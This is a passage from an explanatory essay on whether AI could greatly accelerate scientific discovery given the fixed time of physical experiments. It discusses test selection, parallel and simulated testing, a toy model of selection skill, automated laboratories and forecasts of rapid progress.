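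Choosing better tests could save the most time. Suppose there are a million possible explanations and each test takes a week. Checking them one at a time would take about 500,000 weeks on average, or 9,600 years. If each test ruled out half of the remaining explanations, the search would take 20 weeks. This saving is far bigger than any in the table of speed-ups, and it comes entirely from thinking. AI systems are already getting better at choosing tests, as the TasteVal results show.

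Few tests divide the possibilities so evenly, though. Learning that one compound fails to kill a tumour may reveal little about the other 999,999. Noise also raises the minimum time. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, it provides 0.53 bits instead of one, so the search takes at least 38 weeks instead of 20.

Running tests in parallel can shorten the wait further. If the learner numbers the explanations in binary, and each test reveals one digit of the true explanation's number, all 20 tests can run in the same week. Tests that each check only one compound can also run in parallel. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds per cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. At that rate, a million compounds would take one machine about 651 cycles, and several machines sharing the work would each need fewer.

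Running many tests at once doesn't work when one test depends on the result of another. Each generation of mice takes about ten weeks to breed, so ten successive generations take about 100 weeks, however many cages there are. Following a million patients for one year also can't show what a drug does in the fifth. A learner also needs the money, equipment and permission to run so many tests at once.

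Some tests can be made faster by making them smaller. *Think Twice* suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall takes √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of one millimetre takes 14 milliseconds and a fall of 55 metres takes 3.3 seconds, about 230 times as long. But a human cell is already tiny and still takes about a day to divide, and a smaller laboratory would not speed that up.

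The fourth way is to simulate. *Think Twice* describes imagined minds that run ten million times faster than ours and test most of their ideas in simulated worlds. It accepts, as Kelly does, that someone has to check the simulations against reality, but the two differ over how often. Engineers no longer build a trial version of every bridge, because the laws they rely on were tested long ago and can be reused for each new design. If checking a simulator takes 50 real tests and the simulator then replaces 5,000, nearly all the waiting disappears.

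Simulation fails where nobody knows the rules well enough, as with cells, or where checking the rules takes as long as the process itself. Learning how cells work is slow partly because measuring what a cell contains kills it, as Transformer points out, so researchers can't watch the same cell develop afterwards. For ageing, checking the rules would take decades. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, saying we might double the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year timeframe without yet knowing it.

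### Luuk's model of a perfect chooser

The arithmetic so far doesn't show how much a learner can gain by choosing tests better when each test takes a fixed amount of time. Luuk built a simulation to find out. He used it to examine forecasts that the rise of a superintelligence would take minutes to weeks, including those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Yudkowsky.

In the simulation, the world has 100 real hypotheses, and the learner starts out knowing ten. Confirming one of the others may improve its abilities, depending partly on what it has already confirmed. The learner can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Another 900 hypotheses never help. At each step, a learner with selection skill β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. Each test takes one unit of time in a digital world and 100 in a physical one, whatever the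 learner's skill.

If a share r of the available hypotheses would help, the chance of picking a helpful one is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

The speed-up from greater skill is then the ratio of this chance for the two learners. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligence. If 5 percent of hypotheses would help, the chances are 0.145 and 0.905, so the superintelligence is 6.2 times faster. As helpful hypotheses become rarer, random picks help less often and the ratio rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If every hypothesis would help, the ratio is 1, because choosing well makes no difference.

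The simulation stayed within that limit. The table shows the average time each learner needed to make every gain it could.

| Time per test | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 100 units | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |

The perfect chooser ran about nine tests in both cases, so most of the difference between 9.4 and 902 comes from the assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long. The physical world was also somewhat harder to search. The simulation works out what follows if physical tests slow a superintelligence down, so it is not independent evidence that they do.

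If a unit is one day, a physical test takes a little over three months, and the ordinary researcher needs 24 years while the superintelligence needs 2.7. That pace rules out a revolution within a week, but it is less discouraging than Luuk suggests and very close to Amodei's idea that decades of progress could happen in years.

The limit of nine also depends on the weaker learner's skill, which nobody has measured. When Luuk set that skill to 0.009, the superintelligence was 55 times faster in the physical world. And a single number for skill leaves out much of what intelligence does. The simulated learner can't think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list, or use one result to judge several others.

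Luuk replies that the perfect chooser wastes almost no tests, so a cleverer learner could save little more. This is true only if every discovery requires one test and the tests run one at a time. If the nine successful hypotheses form three stages, and those within a stage don't depend on each other, a learner that ran each stage's tests together would finish in about 300 units instead of 902. Alternatively, it could use three tests to prove a new method that takes 10 units per test, then run all nine in another 90, for a total of 390. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption and acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster, though someone would first have to build and check them.

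Oddly, the model's perfect chooser always knows which hypothesis will pass but must still run the test. This is because Luuk counts a hypothesis as knowledge only when it passes an experiment, as the Higgs boson did in 2012. He says that his model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. But a learner that wants to build something may not need to confirm every step. If it is 99 percent sure of each of nine independent steps, it can build the final product and test only that, with a 91 percent chance that it works. At 80 percent per step, the chance falls to 13 percent, and the intermediate tests are worth the time. How much time a superintelligence could save therefore depends on how reliable its reasoning is before the test.

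Luuk also modelled the delays from rules and approvals that worry Cowen by making ten of the most important physical tests take five times as long. The superintelligence's time rose from 979 to 1,846 units, while the ordinary researcher's rose only from 8,753 to 10,093. The superintelligence's advantage shrank from 8.9 times to 5.5 because it had been wasting so little time that the new delays made up a large part of its total.

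### What automated laboratories can do

Some laboratories are already trying to shorten the time between tests. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and examine the results with X-rays, while an AI agent interprets the data and proposes what to make next. The lab completes these rounds about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). Using robots doesn't shorten the baking itself. Working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 accounts for a factor of about four, so the remaining factor of about 24 presumably comes from handling many samples at once and losing less time between steps.

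The lab still needs people. If a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out at night, everything may stop until a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and tries to fix it. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

The results also take time to check. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Other scientists doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims, and a correction followed about two years later. The robots sped up making the materials much more than identifying them.

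Biology is harder to automate. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that works on ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with research that requires many small decisions and a delicate touch, such as handling wriggling mouse pups. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also finds that the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically do remains a significant constraint.

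Researchers have partly got round this by choosing problems with quick tests. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen target. Most biological molecules are slow and expensive to make and test. The team picked aptamers because it could test many at once and get a measurement even for those that failed. When the team tried the designs on several targets, many stuck to the wrong ones. The agents used the raw sequencing data to work out which patterns caused this, then switched to other structures and restored the selectivity. This is good evidence that AI can learn from failed experiments over several rounds, but weak evidence about how fast biology in general could go, because the researchers chose the problem for its speed.

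*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, found only nine systems that ran the complete cycle from hypothesis to test to new hypothesis. Seven of them used a program or other mechanical check to judge the results. Only one, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, had external validation from a physical experiment, and it did not use a language model.

A program that checks one mathematical proof or piece of software per second can do 31.5 million checks a year, while a laboratory that needs a week per round can do 52 rounds. Mathematicians and AI systems can therefore test a huge number of guesses, even if most are wrong, and the machine-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP show how much this approach can achieve. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that AI has improved on decades-old mathematical results by generating and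 scoring large numbers of candidates. Biomedical researchers can't copy the method directly, because each of their tests is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that physical results need interpreting, as the A-Lab's researchers discovered.

### Which fields forecasters expect to move first

Most forecasts of very rapid progress start with fields where tests are quick. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects mathematics and other theoretical subjects to speed up first, and other fields to follow depending on how well each can remove its bottlenecks in checking results. Luuk makes a similar exception for purely digital work, such as finding flaws in software, where a superintelligence could run trials at computer speed.

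The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI research to take off first, with robots and factories coming later. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned him about a scenario for 2027 that he and his colleagues published that April. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI think at 50 times human speed, which amounts to 15 million tireless researchers. Yet they improve AI methods only 50 times faster than people would, because they lack computing power for experiments. This is a version of Kelly's limit, but the tests take hours or days instead of years.

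By Amdahl's law, even a 50-fold speed-up would require cutting waiting to no more than 2 percent of the original total time. If waiting took 40 percent to begin with, the AIs would have to get 20 times as much out of each hour of computing, or have far more computers. The best model in TasteVal gets 2.3 times as much as the experts, although that figure has been doubling every few months.

AI companies' plans for biology rely on faster laboratories as well as faster thought. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues AI and automation could cut experiments from months to days. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partnerships with the two institutes are meant to let AI agents take over slow work in analysis, coordination and experiments. Cutting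 months to days is plausible when most of the time is spent preparing samples or waiting for a free machine, but not when it is spent waiting for an animal to grow old.

Medicine may therefore advance very unevenly. Teslo expects investment to favour diseases in which a trial can show a benefit quickly, as it already does in cancer. A 2015 study that she cites found that companies invested 112 percent more in blood cancers than in solid tumours, and attributed this to early measures of benefit that allow shorter trials in blood cancers. Ageing would come last, because the most direct test of a treatment is to see how long people live.
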